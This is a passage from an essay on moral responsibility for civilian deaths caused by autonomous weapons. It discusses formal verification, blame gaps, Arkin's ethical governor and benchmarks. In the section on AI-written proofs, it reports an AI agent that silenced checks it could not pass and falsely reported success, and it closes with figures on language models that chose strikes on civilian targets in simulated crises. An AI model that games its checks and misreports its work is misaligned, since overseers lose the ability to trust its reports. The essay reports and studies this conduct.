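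This kind of proof would be useful for a weapon because it rules out mistakes caused by slight camera noise or by an enemy who subtly alters the image. But it covers only images that differ from one picture by no more than a small permitted amount, and a photograph of the same truck from another angle differs by far more. To prove that the classifier recognises water trucks in general, engineers would have to specify every arrangement of pixels that shows one. Nobody knows how to do that, which is the main reason for training a classifier on examples.

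Rounding is also a problem for proofs about networks. Many verification methods assume exact numbers, but computers round them. Ladner and colleagues changed their rules in 2026 because rounding had allowed one tool to prove a property and another to find an exception to it, with both answers counted as correct. They acknowledge that the new rules don't fully solve this, since a result very close to the boundary between two labels may depend on the software and hardware that run the network. A proof about the idealised network could therefore fail to hold in a few borderline cases on the drone's own computer.

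### Proofs written by AI

For a long time, verification was too slow and expensive for most software. In 1985 Smith put the limit at programs of a few hundred lines. By 2026 AI agents had made much larger proofs practical. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Anthropic's Claude Code to help verify xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. A separate program checked the proofs, so the two researchers did not have to read them, but they designed the overall approach and were heavily involved in writing the specifications. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

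The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official processor description that the proof relied on. Kaashoek and Zeldovich are careful not to claim that xv6 is now free of bugs. Their main theorem describes which outputs may appear on the screen after a user types certain commands. It does not guarantee that any output will appear, and it does not show that one program cannot spy on another.

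Making proofs easier to produce does not ensure that the specification is right. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had AI agents write and verify security software, and a proof tool confirmed all 49,280 of the conditions it had to check. In one program for secure connections, however, the agent had swapped two items in the calculation of the encryption keys. Nobody had specified their order, so the proofs were valid, and the mistake was found only when the program tried to exchange encrypted messages with independent software. Philipp estimates, from a single comparison, that this method needed 20 to 40 times less human labour than verification by hand. He concludes that the main job left for people is to check the specification against what the software is supposed to do.

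They also have to watch the agents. At one point an agent silenced checks it could not pass and reported success, and a human reviewer caught it. Philipp then forbade the method the agent had used, but the behaviour came back in another form.

The programs that check proofs can also be wrong. In August 2026, Brossard warned in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that Lean, a widely used proof checker, had accepted proofs of false statements, including 0 = 1. Its developers had released a fix by then, but in September the security firm Trail of Bits showed in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) that a later version had accepted a bogus proof. Someone has to construct such a proof deliberately, so an honest engineer is unlikely to produce one. The danger is greater when the proof comes from a supplier who wants to sell a weapon, or from an AI agent that has learned to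 satisfy the checker by any means.

### Is ethical behaviour undecidable?

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) describe a situation in which one of two actions is clearly right and all the relevant information is available, yet no computer can always tell which action it is. They argue that no engineering can remove this limit. If this limit applied to every weapon, nobody could prove that a weapon would behave ethically.

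In one thought experiment, an engineer with a criminal past delivers the software for a railway switch. A robot must release her if the software is safe, and detain her if it could ever send a train onto a track where people are working. The engineer hands over the complete code and promises that it always finishes its calculations quickly.

The argument relies on the halting problem. No algorithm can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Now take any program B and any input y. The engineer could write switch software that works as follows:

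1. It receives a signal of length n.
2. It runs B on y for n steps.
3. If B has stopped by then, it sends the train towards the workers. Otherwise it sends the train down the safe track.

This software always finishes quickly, but some signal will endanger the workers if, and only if, B eventually stops. A robot that could recognise all dangerous switch software could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Any robot that tries will either misjudge some software or never reach an answer.

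The mathematics is sound, but the robot's task is unusually hard because it must judge any program it might be given. An army buying a drone can refuse software that comes without a proof. Finding a proof may be difficult or impossible, but checking a finished one is a mechanical task that always ends. The programmer can also design the software to make the proof easier, for instance by putting the check of the label immediately before the firing signal. Englert and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which producers supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. The drawback is that the army will turn away some safe programs because nobody has managed to prove them safe.

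The paper also concedes that the impossible cases may be rare and artificial. Its theorem applies to an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A real drone has finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every state the drone can be in, although in practice there would usually be too many.

The result still matters for a machine that must judge unknown software before it acts. Englert and colleagues imagine military drones that land on self-driving vehicles, inspect their programs and destroy any convoy controlled by malicious code. Such a drone would sometimes misjudge a program or never reach a decision. The drone in the water truck case instead lacks a fact about the vehicle in front of it. Englert and colleagues give an example of this problem too, in which someone shoots a saboteur at a railway switch without knowing that rust has already jammed the switch. They point out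 that missing facts limit people as much as machines.

They worry that a government might use the theorem as an excuse and call an unlawful killing a "*provably* unavoidable exception". The excuse would fail for most weapons, because the theorem does not force anyone to buy software that lacks a proof of correctness, or to send a drone with a known error rate down a crowded road.

### Who stands behind each assumption?

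After the strike on the water truck, a valid proof would let investigators rule out that the software fired without the required label. The remaining explanations would be that the classifier mislabeled the truck or that one of the proof's assumptions was false. A record of the labels would help investigators find out which. Englert and colleagues propose that every machine keep such a log, with digital signatures to prevent tampering, and have a registered legal custodian who is responsible if it does wrong.

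The proof can also help investigators find the right people to question. To complete it, engineers have to state what they are taking for granted, and an army could require a name beside each assumption. It could add the assumptions behind the patrol itself, which the proof does not cover. For the drone, part of the record might look like this:

| Assumption | Who wrote it | Who approved it | Who relied on it |
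|---|---|---|---|
| The label "military truck" is enough to permit a strike | Manufacturer's engineers | Army lawyer | Commander |
| The classifier mistakes at most 0.1% of civilian trucks | Tester | Procurement officer | Commander |
| About 900 civilian trucks use the road | Intelligence officer | Commander | Commander |
| The weapon fires only on the software's signal | Hardware supplier | Tester | Programmer |

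If 9,900 civilian trucks were using the road, the intelligence officer would have to explain the estimate and the commander would have to explain why he accepted it. They would be answerable but not necessarily to blame, since the estimate might have been careful and a bridge closure that morning might have sent thousands of trucks onto the road.

A manufacturer could abuse the record of assumptions by listing so many that the commander would be held responsible for every failure. To prevent this, the army would have to ask whether the person who relied on an assumption had the time and knowledge to check it. A commander can ask for a new traffic count, for example, but he cannot inspect the wiring of the firing circuit.

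AI-written proofs could depend on parts that no person wrote or checked. In Philipp's project, an agent wrote the specifications and a person reviewed them, so the reviewer would be the one to ask about a mistake. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods (2026)* describes a project in which AI agents built verified checking programs. Human and independent reviews of the specifications found real defects, including some in published standards. But no human read the parsers, which translate input for the checkers, even though the results depended on them. If a weapon's proof relied on a part like that and the part failed, only the people who had decided to trust it unread would be left to question.

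## Who is to blame for wrongful deaths when the weapon is as reliable as required?

An army might buy only verified code, test its classifier on thousands of real trucks and count the traffic before each patrol. This would pose a dilemma for critics who say that nobody can answer for the drone's killings. If this work makes the drone predictable, the commander controls it much as he controls artillery, so the gap in responsibility should shrink. If the drone still exercises its own judgement, the gap may remain, but the proof of its code covers only the limits within which it chooses. Engineers might prove that it never leaves the road corridor, fires after two hours or fires more than four missiles, without knowing which vehicles it will pick. This is also a problem for the weapon's defenders, because the proof does not cover the judgement that they hope will spare civilians.

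Many weapons fall between these extremes. In his 2016 article, Sparrow defines an autonomous weapon as one complex enough that, even when it is working perfectly, some uncertainty remains about whom it will attack and why. A weapon that relies on a well-tested classifier fits this description, because the commander can know its error rate without knowing which trucks it will misclassify.

### The reliable assassin

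Sparrow thinks reliability does not restore control. The child assassin in his example may be more likely than a bomb to kill the right person, but the child could always do otherwise.

Suppose the bomb kills the intended person 80 times in 100 and the child does so 99 times in 100. If the bomb kills a neighbour instead, the man who dropped it is responsible for taking a 20 percent risk. It would be odd if he could escape responsibility by sending the child, which carries a 1 percent risk. And when the child kills the right person, the sender has got what he wanted, and hardly anyone would say that the death was beyond his control. Sparrow's remark shows that the sender can't guarantee the outcome, but people are responsible for many things they couldn't guarantee.

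His point is stronger when the child kills the wrong person for its own reasons, which the sender could not have foreseen. Even then, the sender decided to send someone armed to that house. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) says the argument for a responsibility gap rests on the assumption that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, and he rejects that assumption.

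But control alone does not make someone blameworthy. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander in Sparrow's case can be morally blamed because he chose to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. By that reasoning, a surgeon would deserve blame for every patient who died on the operating table, since she chose to operate and knew that some patients die. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm caused by teams of humans and AI, also requires that the person's action was faulty. A reckless person foresees harm and does nothing to prevent it, and a negligent person does not consider harm that is probable. A commander who foresaw the errors and took every reasonable precaution against them was neither reckless nor negligent. Whether he deserves blame depends on whether he was allowed to take the remaining risk.

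### A bridge and a malaria drug

Simpson and Müller answer that question with their idea of a tolerance level, the degree of reliability a system must reach. They give the example of a bridge, which engineers might have to build to last 100 years in temperatures between −20 and +50 °C, survive an earthquake of magnitude 5.0 and carry vehicles of up to 5 tons. Whoever sets these figures has to balance the cost of a stronger bridge against its value, the harm if it fails, and who would suffer that harm.

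If the bridge falls down, the standard helps to identify who is at fault. A driver who took a 7-ton truck across is responsible for the collapse. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, she is responsible, and so probably is the official who inspected her work. If she built exactly what the law required and had no reason to know that the requirement was too low, the responsibility is public. But suppose the bridge falls in a flood after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years, and protecting the bridge against it would have wasted money needed elsewhere. Simpson and Müller say that nobody is at fault for those deaths, just as nobody is usually at fault when lightning kills someone.

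Investigators can often tell whether a collapsed bridge was reliable enough by examining that bridge alone, but they cannot judge a drug from one patient's reaction. Simpson and Müller's example is mefloquine, which prevents malaria but makes some people hallucinate. Suppose the standard is that no more than one patient in 1,000 should hallucinate. If Andy takes the drug and hallucinates, finding out whether it meets that standard requires counting the hallucinations among everyone who took it. The company that sells the drug is responsible for Andy's hallucinations because it knowingly sells something that can cause serious harm, and it may owe him compensation. But it is not to blame if the drug met the standard and was worth selling.

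An autonomous weapon resembles the drug, since one burnt water truck does not show whether the fleet is reliable enough. Simpson and Müller divide the duties between three parties:

- Public authorities must set the tolerance level, test each type of weapon and license it. If they fail to regulate, they are to blame for killings that the required standard would have prevented.
- Engineers must build the weapon to the required standard. If they fall short, they are to blame for the wrongful killings that result.
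- Commanders must use the weapon only in the conditions for which the authorities set the standard. A commander who sends a drone licensed for empty desert down a busy highway is to blame for what it does there.

### When everyone has done their duty

Simpson and Müller's main result follows from this division:

1. Nobody deserves blame for failing to do something that morality did not require.
2. The moral tolerance level is, by definition, the degree of reliability that morality requires.
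3. If that level is short of perfection, a weapon can meet it and still kill some civilians by mistake.
4. If the authorities, the engineers and the commander have all done their duty, none of them has failed to do anything that morality required.
5. Therefore nobody deserves blame for those deaths.

If the standard permitted one attack on a civilian for every 100 on combatants, for instance, nobody would be to blame for that one attack. Simpson and Müller call this the "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap". Unlike Sparrow's gap, it could arise with a machine that has no purposes of its own, such as an automatic lift.

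Simpson and Müller think that when a sufficiently reliable weapon mistakenly strikes and kills a civilian, the strike may infringe the victim's right to live without violating it. They borrow this distinction from the philosopher Judith Thomson. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one infringes that worker's right not to be killed, but does not violate it if diverting the trolley was permissible.

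Better verification can reduce wrongful deaths while raising the share for which nobody is to blame. Suppose an army's drones carry out 10,000 strikes in a year and wrongly kill 100 civilians. Eighty die because of software faults that careful engineers would have caught, and twenty because of classifier mistakes that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The next year the army verifies its software and eliminates the avoidable faults. Another 10,000 strikes wrongly kill twenty civilians, all through mistakes that involved no negligence. The share of wrongful deaths with nobody to blame has risen from 20% to 100%.

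This is plainly an improvement, because verification prevented 80 deaths and added none to the 20 for which nobody was to blame. But such deaths can multiply if the army trusts the drones and so uses them more. At the same error rate, 50,000 strikes would again kill 100 civilians, and nobody would be to blame for any of them.

Although verification clears manufacturers that use it, it can also create new grounds for blaming those that do not. When proofs were practical only for short programs, a manufacturer was not negligent merely for lacking a proof of a long one. Now that AI agents can help write much larger proofs, omitting one might be negligent.

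### Four ways of sharing a risk

The answer depends on whether morality permits a standard short of perfection. Simpson and Müller take seriously the argument that it does not, because sending drones in place of soldiers makes an army's own soldiers safer while exposing the enemy's civilians to a new danger that they never accepted and do not benefit from. They compare this to a version of *The Wind in the Willows* in which only Toads own cars and Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. The pedestrians would gain nothing from the Toads' driving, so whenever a car ran one over, somebody, usually a Toad, would be to blame.

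Simpson and Müller examine the argument with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. In a population of 20 million, each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some danger, so about 40 people will die. Lenman compares two policies, E and F, and they add G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for all 20 million | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
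| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for 1 million people | 1 + 10 = 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for 10 million people | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for all 20 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but seems wrong, because it makes a million people five times as likely to die so that the others are safer. Lenman holds that anyone who imposes a risk must take all reasonable precautions and be able to justify them to each person affected. Nobody could justify F to those million people in terms of their own interests.

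Policy G is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than doing nothing would. Half the population escapes the danger, and the other half faces half the original risk. H would be fairer, with the same number of deaths, so it would be wrong to choose G if H were available. Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons offer only G. The army's soldiers escape the danger, and the enemy's civilians still face some. In their view, the civilians benefit if the drones are less dangerous to them than the soldiers would have been. They compare the drones to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, but the villagers are better off if it is less likely to drown them than the floods were.

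They conclude that a weapon must meet two conditions. Let r₁ be a civilian's risk of wrongful death from an all-human force, and r₂ the same risk from a force that includes autonomous weapons.

- r₂ must be lower than r₁.
- r₂ must be as low as technology allows.

Under the first condition, an army may not make enemy civilians less safe to protect its own soldiers, though some philosophers would allow this. The second would require an army to build a perfect weapon if it could.

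Simpson and Müller expected weapons to meet these conditions most easily in the air, underwater, in space and on nearly empty land. They also thought that machines patrolling the border of eastern Ukraine could soon use heat and shape to tell tanks and artillery from ordinary vehicles. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was attacking a petrol station in a city, where both conditions would be much harder to meet.

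Policy F can also return unnoticed, because r₁ and r₂ are averages over all the enemy's civilians. For example, in a district of 100,000 civilians, soldiers might wrongly kill one in 1,000, or 100 people. Drones might instead kill 30 of the 99,000 people who do not drive water trucks and 20 of the 1,000 who do. The total would fall from 100 to 50, but a driver's risk would rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The average would satisfy the first condition, yet the army could not justify the drones to the drivers. If each person is owed a justification, as Lenman's view requires, the army must compare the risks for each group whose danger it can estimate separately, which is a more demanding test than comparing two totals.

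### Consent under threat

Some defenders of drones say that civilians prefer them. Sparrow discusses Brian Williams's claim that people in Pakistan's tribal areas would rather have drone attacks on militants than operations by the Pakistani army, which do more damage. Sparrow replies that such consent is in many ways coerced. The attacker tells civilians that it will endanger them either with machines or with soldiers who are more dangerous. Choosing the machines may be rational, but this does not justify the attack.

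Simpson and Müller ask whether civilians could reasonably object to a lower risk, not whether they have actually consented. But Sparrow's reply exposes a weakness in their comparison with the dam. The village council did not cause the floods, whereas the army that offers to reduce the danger of war is also creating it. If the army is fighting a just war and would otherwise have to send soldiers, r₁ is a reasonable starting point. If it has no right to be there, exposing civilians to r₁ already wrongs them, and a smaller wrong does not become permissible because the alternative was worse. Whoever ordered the war would then be to blame, even if the weapon met both conditions.

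### Who measures the risk?

Whether r₂ is lower than r₁ is a factual question, which Simpson and Müller call deep and difficult. They cite Arkin, who expects the machines to be safer for civilians, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey, who argues the opposite. One difficulty is that nobody can observe what soldiers would have done on a patrol that a drone carried out instead. Another is that a careless army has a high r₁, so its drones meet the first condition more easily than a careful army's. Only the second condition prevents the careless army from benefiting from its own bad record.

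Small samples add to the uncertainty. Suppose the standard allows one strike in 100 to wrongly kill a civilian, and a drone's true rate is two in 100. There is about a 40 percent chance that no more than one of its first 100 strikes will wrongly kill a civilian, in which case the drone will appear to meet the standard.

One body makes mefloquine and another can decide whether it is safe enough, but with a weapon the state is the regulator, the buyer and the user. It also holds most of the records, and the people at risk usually cannot vote in its elections. The state may also be in a hurry. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, notes that the United States' 2025 National Security Strategy promised dominance in autonomous weapons, and that a January 2026 memo set out a plan to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. An official who must decide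 whether r₂ is low enough would be working for a government that wants the weapon approved, though this does not show that anyone at the Pentagon has misjudged a weapon's safety.

Simpson and Müller want international organisations to hold "badly ordered societies" to account, but well-ordered societies have the same conflict of interest. Without a credible outside count of mistaken strikes, a government could describe any of them as a failure that the standard allows. Englert and colleagues feared that governments would misuse a theorem about computers in a similar way. The blameworthiness gap applies only if the authorities set and enforced a proper standard, so the state should have to prove that they did before anyone accepts that nobody is to blame.

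### Is it acceptable to blame nobody for a killing?

Some writers see the lack of blame as an advantage. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that young soldiers now carry much of the moral burden of their nation's wars, and that being culpable is bad for a person. It concludes that a state should use autonomous weapons once they obey the laws of war as well as systems with a human in the loop do on average. This standard is weaker than Simpson and Müller's because it doesn't require the risk to civilians to fall. Sparing a soldier from guilt is certainly good when it means that the wrong never happens. If the same number of civilians die, it helps the soldier but not the civilians, whose families lose someone to hold to account.

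Sparrow objects to using human performance as the standard. If a soldier deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants, he says, it is no defence that others typically kill three. Armies may reasonably demand perfect conduct from soldiers, even though they rarely get it. He thinks that knowingly sending a machine that will sometimes hit civilians could be defensible only if the number of civilian deaths were all that mattered.

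But the two civilians in his example died through malice or carelessness. The deaths in Simpson and Müller's gap involve neither, and nobody expects soldiers never to make an honest mistake. Simpson and Müller also care about more than the total number of deaths, since they would reject policy F even though it saves lives. Sparrow's better point is that a commander who sends a fleet knows it will kill some civilians, whereas a soldier who shoots the wrong man in the dark did not plan to. The comparison with lightning is therefore a poor one, because nobody decides to send it. Yet a general who sends 10,000 careful soldiers into a city also knows that a few will make fatal mistakes, and people do not usually think he deserves blame for each one if he had good reason to send them and had trained them well.

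Sparrow's 2007 test rejects any weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes. If "responsible" means blameworthy, the carelessly built drone does better on this test than the verified one, because most of its victims' families can blame a negligent engineer. A test that favours the more dangerous of two similar weapons cannot be right, but the test makes more sense if "responsible" means answerable. Simpson and Müller say the drug company remains responsible for Andy's hallucinations even though it did nothing wrong. By the same reasoning, the army that sent the drone knowing it would make mistakes must answer to the water truck driver's family, even if it met every standard.

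### When no death is wrongful

An infallible weapon would cause no wrongful deaths, but in 2007 Sparrow demanded that someone accept responsibility for every death in war, including those of enemy soldiers. The widow of a soldier killed driving a military truck may accept that he was a lawful target and still want to know who ordered attacks on that road and why, which she could not learn from a certificate that the drone never makes mistakes.

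Sparrow developed the idea of respect further in 2016, arguing that to respect an enemy, an attacker must recognise what about him makes him a legitimate target. This requires a relationship between two people, even if one is about to kill the other. When a machine selects the target, he wrote, there is in a fundamental sense "no one who decides whether the target of the attack should live or die". This remains true however accurate the machine is.

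Sparrow supported his concession that the robot may be only a means by comparing it with older weapons. An officer who fires a cruise missile at map coordinates 1,000 kilometres away does not usually know whom it will kill, and someone who lays a mine cannot know. If these people can still stand in a relationship of respect to their victims, perhaps the officer who launches an autonomous weapon can too. But Sparrow cautioned that the comparison may make people more uneasy about mines rather than reassure them about robots. He added that the more a weapon's supporters praise its ability to make complex decisions without people, the harder it is for them to call it a mere tool.

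Sparrow therefore gave more weight to what using such weapons expresses. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for him. Custom partly determines what counts as contempt. Sparrow cited a survey in which many people were hostile to robots that kill, and took this to mean that sending one now shows disrespect. Jenkins and Purves replied that using autonomous weapons is consistent with respect when sending soldiers would be permissible and the weapons would kill fewer civilians.

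Simpson and Müller accept that the horror of being killed by a robot could matter. If it were deep and widespread enough, they say, the tolerance level might have to be perfection, and somebody would then be to blame for every mistaken killing. They expect the horror to fade as robots become ordinary, as early reluctance to use supermarket self-checkouts did. Whether or not they are right, disrespect is a reason not to send the weapon. It does not make the person who sent it harder to find, just as an officer who treats his enemies like vermin can still be asked why he did so.

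The commander can usually explain the attack to the soldier's widow. He can say that the road supplied the front, that he wanted to stop military trucks using it, and that he sent the drone during the two hours when most of them travelled. He cannot say why it struck her husband's truck and not the next one, but soldiers who ambush a convoy may have no better answer. Because this drone is infallible, his reason for attacking military trucks applies to every truck it hits. If the drone were only reliable enough and hit the water truck, that reason would not apply. He could tell the driver's family why he took the risk, but he would have no reason for killing the driver.

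Even if a drone is infallible, the commander who deploys it may be unable to explain why the deaths it causes were justified. Suppose it destroys a military truck beside a house and kills two people inside, having correctly calculated that their deaths were not excessive compared with the military gain. The commander can explain why he wanted the truck destroyed, but if he never considered the people in the house, he cannot explain why destroying the truck was worth their lives. If he tells their relatives that the drone is always right, he assures them that a good reason exists without saying what it is. He could give them his own reason if he had decided before the patrol how much danger to bystanders a truck was worth and set the drone's limits accordingly.

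## What does programming ethics into a weapon change?

Before a patrol, a commander could decide how much risk to bystanders is acceptable when attacking a truck, and software could then keep the drone within that limit. Ronald Arkin designed his ethical governor to do this, naming it after the steam-engine governor, which kept the engine running within safe limits. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, write that Arkin's team is usually credited with the first working program that reasons about ethics.

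Arkin hopes that robots will one day treat civilians more humanely than soldiers do. A soldier may shoot because he fears for his life. Engineers could build a robot that puts civilians' lives before its own survival, as *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) recommends.

### How the governor works

The governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It uses two lists of rules. Prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war and stay the same from mission to mission, such as the rule against attacking hospitals. Obligations come from the orders for a particular mission, such as an order to attack enemy convoys in a certain area. Whenever the drone's software proposes an attack, the governor runs through these steps:

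1. *Check the identification.* The camera software supplies a label for the target and a certainty score. If the score is below a limit that people chose before the mission, the drone does not fire.
2. *Check the prohibitions.* If any of them applies, the drone does not fire.
3. *Check the obligations.* At least one must apply. It isn't enough that the law would permit the attack.
4. *Search for the least harmful attack.* The governor starts with the most effective weapon and tries each point from which the drone could release it. It rejects any point that would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage for the others, and keeps the one with the least harm.
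5. *Compare the harm with the importance of the target.* If the harm is too great, the governor switches to a less effective weapon and searches again. If it runs out of weapons, the drone does not fire.

Arkin's prototype ranked targets from 1 to 5. Rank 1 justified no harm to civilians or their property, rank 2 justified a little, and only rank 5 justified a great deal. The team invented these values for a demonstration. In one simulated mission, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. It permitted the strike because the programmers had already set how much harm such a target would justify.

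### The governor and the water truck

Suppose the drone that destroyed the water truck had carried a governor.

| Check | What the software finds | Who decided in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Is the identification certain enough? | The score for "military truck" is 0.97 and the limit is 0.95 | The mission planner who chose the limit |
| Does a prohibition apply? | No hospital or cultural site is nearby, and the truck is inside the permitted area | The lawyers and programmers who wrote the list |
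| Does an obligation apply? | Yes, the drone must attack military trucks on this road | The commander |
| Is the harm to civilians acceptable? | The software expects none, because it takes the driver for a soldier | The officials who set the acceptable levels of harm |

The drone fires and kills the driver without breaking a rule. A prohibition on attacking civilian vehicles would not save him, because the governor would apply it to the truck's label, not the truck itself. Dennis and Fisher point out that Arkin's team assumed accurate identification and supplied it to the governor in its own tests.

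In other versions of the case, the governor would have saved lives. If the score had been 0.93, the drone would not have fired. If a real military truck had stopped beside a house, the governor could have found a release point that spared the family inside, or blocked the attack. If the planner had set the limit at 0.98, the water truck would have survived, but so would some of the military trucks that the commander wanted to stop. By choosing the limit, the planner therefore decides how much danger drivers on that road should face.

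### The override

Arkin and colleagues let people override the governor in either direction. One operator can stop an attack immediately, but forcing one that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and her immediate superior. The software first shows the operator each rule the attack would break, and she has to tick them off one by one. It then reports the override to higher authorities. Arkin told Hyman, a science writer, that he hoped a message to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks.

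If two people override the governor and kill civilians unlawfully, they are easy to blame because both saw the rule and chose to break it. But nobody overrode it when the drone hit the water truck. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the override, so that the system can only make mistakes by not firing. However, it could still fire wrongly if the camera software mislabelled a target.

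### The responsibility advisor

Arkin and colleagues did not expect the governor to settle who was responsible. They designed a second program, the "responsibility advisor", which an operator must go through before a mission:

1. She enters her name, military ID number and the date of her last training, and the software checks that she is authorised.
2. She picks a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
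3. She reads each obligation to use force in plain language, with examples from past cases, and accepts them one at a time.
4. She does the same for any prohibition that has changed since her training.
5. She types her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

In a test of a prototype, an experimenter played a new user in two scenarios. The software showed the right obligations and prohibitions, but the test did not measure whether operators who saw them would obey the law more often.

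The advisor is needed because coding the laws of war does not by itself make anyone responsible. Arkin and colleagues also want the officer who writes the rules of engagement and the person who translates them into code to take responsibility for their work. Their answer to Sparrow is that his problem can be solved if people explicitly accept responsibility at every stage, though they admit it would be naïve to expect the advisor to solve everything.

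The governor's designers answer Matthias by keeping opaque machine learning out of it. Its rules may change between missions but not during one, and the operator must be told of every change. But the designers do not apply these restrictions to the camera software, so the unpredictability that worried Matthias can enter at the first check, before the governor applies any of its rules.

The operator becomes answerable when she types her name, because investigators know whom to question and she cannot claim that nobody told her what the drone would attack. But typing her name does not make her blameworthy if she had no way to test the classifier. People routinely accept software terms without reading them, and a soldier with a superior waiting may find it even harder to stop and object. Her acceptance means little unless she understands the risk and is free to refuse. Otherwise, the army could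 use her signature to shift blame from the people who chose the limit of 0.95.

### A robot that engineers proved ethical

The governor's rules are explicit, so engineers can try to prove that a machine follows them. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, did this for a robot that protects people. They began with an earlier experiment by Winfield, in which a small robot had to reach a target while other robots, standing in for humans, headed for a hole. The robot could divert them by moving into their path. In the basic design, the robot simulates each possible action before moving and scores the result for each party as 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. If some actions are safer for the human than others, it chooses the safest, even if that means bumping into the human.

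Winfield's robot saved a single "human" in danger every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

To make a proof possible, Dennis and colleagues rewrote the program for a grid of five squares by five with a hole in the centre. The robot could move to any square in one step. Each of the two humans had a 50 percent chance of stepping towards the hole at each turn. A model checker then searched every possible run, with these results:

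- The robot always reaches its target.
- Whenever the robot believes that a human is in danger and that it has a safe path to him, it never comes to believe that he has fallen in.
- The proof that no human ever falls in fails, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and the human.

The first human never fell into the hole, but the second did about 72 percent of the time. The robot had not broken its ethical rules. It always moved first to a far corner, because that was the closest it could safely get to its target, and from there the hole blocked its path to the second human. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among suitable squares. Someone asking why the second human fell would therefore have to question whoever wrote the rule for choosing between equally ethical moves, even though that rule might have looked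 like an ordinary programming decision.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the ethical component alone, with four abstract actions. Each action could have any combination of four bad outcomes, such as a human falling in or a robot colliding with something. That makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, cases. They proved that the component never selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole unless every other action is predicted to do the same. The proof covers predicted outcomes, so actual outcomes still depend on how accurate the simulator is. The robot also looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless move that leaves it with only harmful ones.

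The proof also assumes that humans take priority over robots. A weapon needs a harder ranking, such as between its own side's soldiers and the enemy's civilians, and no proof can supply that ranking.

### Measuring ethics at DARPA

The American military research agency DARPA wants to measure how well machines follow such rules. According to the agency's *ASIMOV* page, its ASIMOV programme aims to create benchmarks for how ethically difficult military tasks are and how ready machines are to perform them. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts for the programme, which Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes as lasting 24 months in two phases.

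No results for the whole programme appear to be public, but *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes a DARPA-funded test. Two of the companies involved, Kitware and Duality, also work on ASIMOV, according to *Duality AI Partners with Two Teams, CoVar and Kitware, on DARPA Program* (Military Embedded Systems, 2025).

The team began with five principles for military AI, which call for systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They broke these down into 135 things a computer can measure in a simulation, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. They then simulated a drone searching for military equipment in 215 configurations, varying the number of civilians and how near they were.

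The drone was good at telling civilians from enemies and usually completed its mission, but it often marked targets that had bystanders close by, even in easy conditions. This is not very surprising, because the conditions Diller and colleagues list for engaging a target concern only how confidently and consistently the drone has identified it, not whether bystanders are nearby. They conclude that nobody should deploy the drone where bystanders are likely.

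The scores can be misleading. In an example from Diller and colleagues, a drone passes three tests with difficulties of 30, 80 and 50 and scores 30, the lowest of the three. On the next run it fails the easiest test, and its score rises to 50. A separate confidence figure falls from 100 to 66 percent to reflect the failure, but a commander who saw only the score would think the drone had improved. Another example measures "ethical difficulty" by the time of day, rain, fog and altitude, which make a vehicle harder to see but don't make the ethical judgment more difficult.

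Even a rough benchmark can affect blame. A commander who had read these results and sent the drone over a crowded market would be reckless, because he would know that it tended to ignore bystanders. Without the test, he might have been able to plead ignorance.

### Testing language models on the law of war

Armies are also considering large language models, the software behind chatbots, for planning attacks. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested three models in 90 simulated crises. In each simulation, one model played six countries for 14 turns and could choose up to three actions per country each turn. The 30 options included diplomatic messages, strikes on airbases, and strikes on refugee camps, hospitals and residential areas.

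| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Average number of such strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 |

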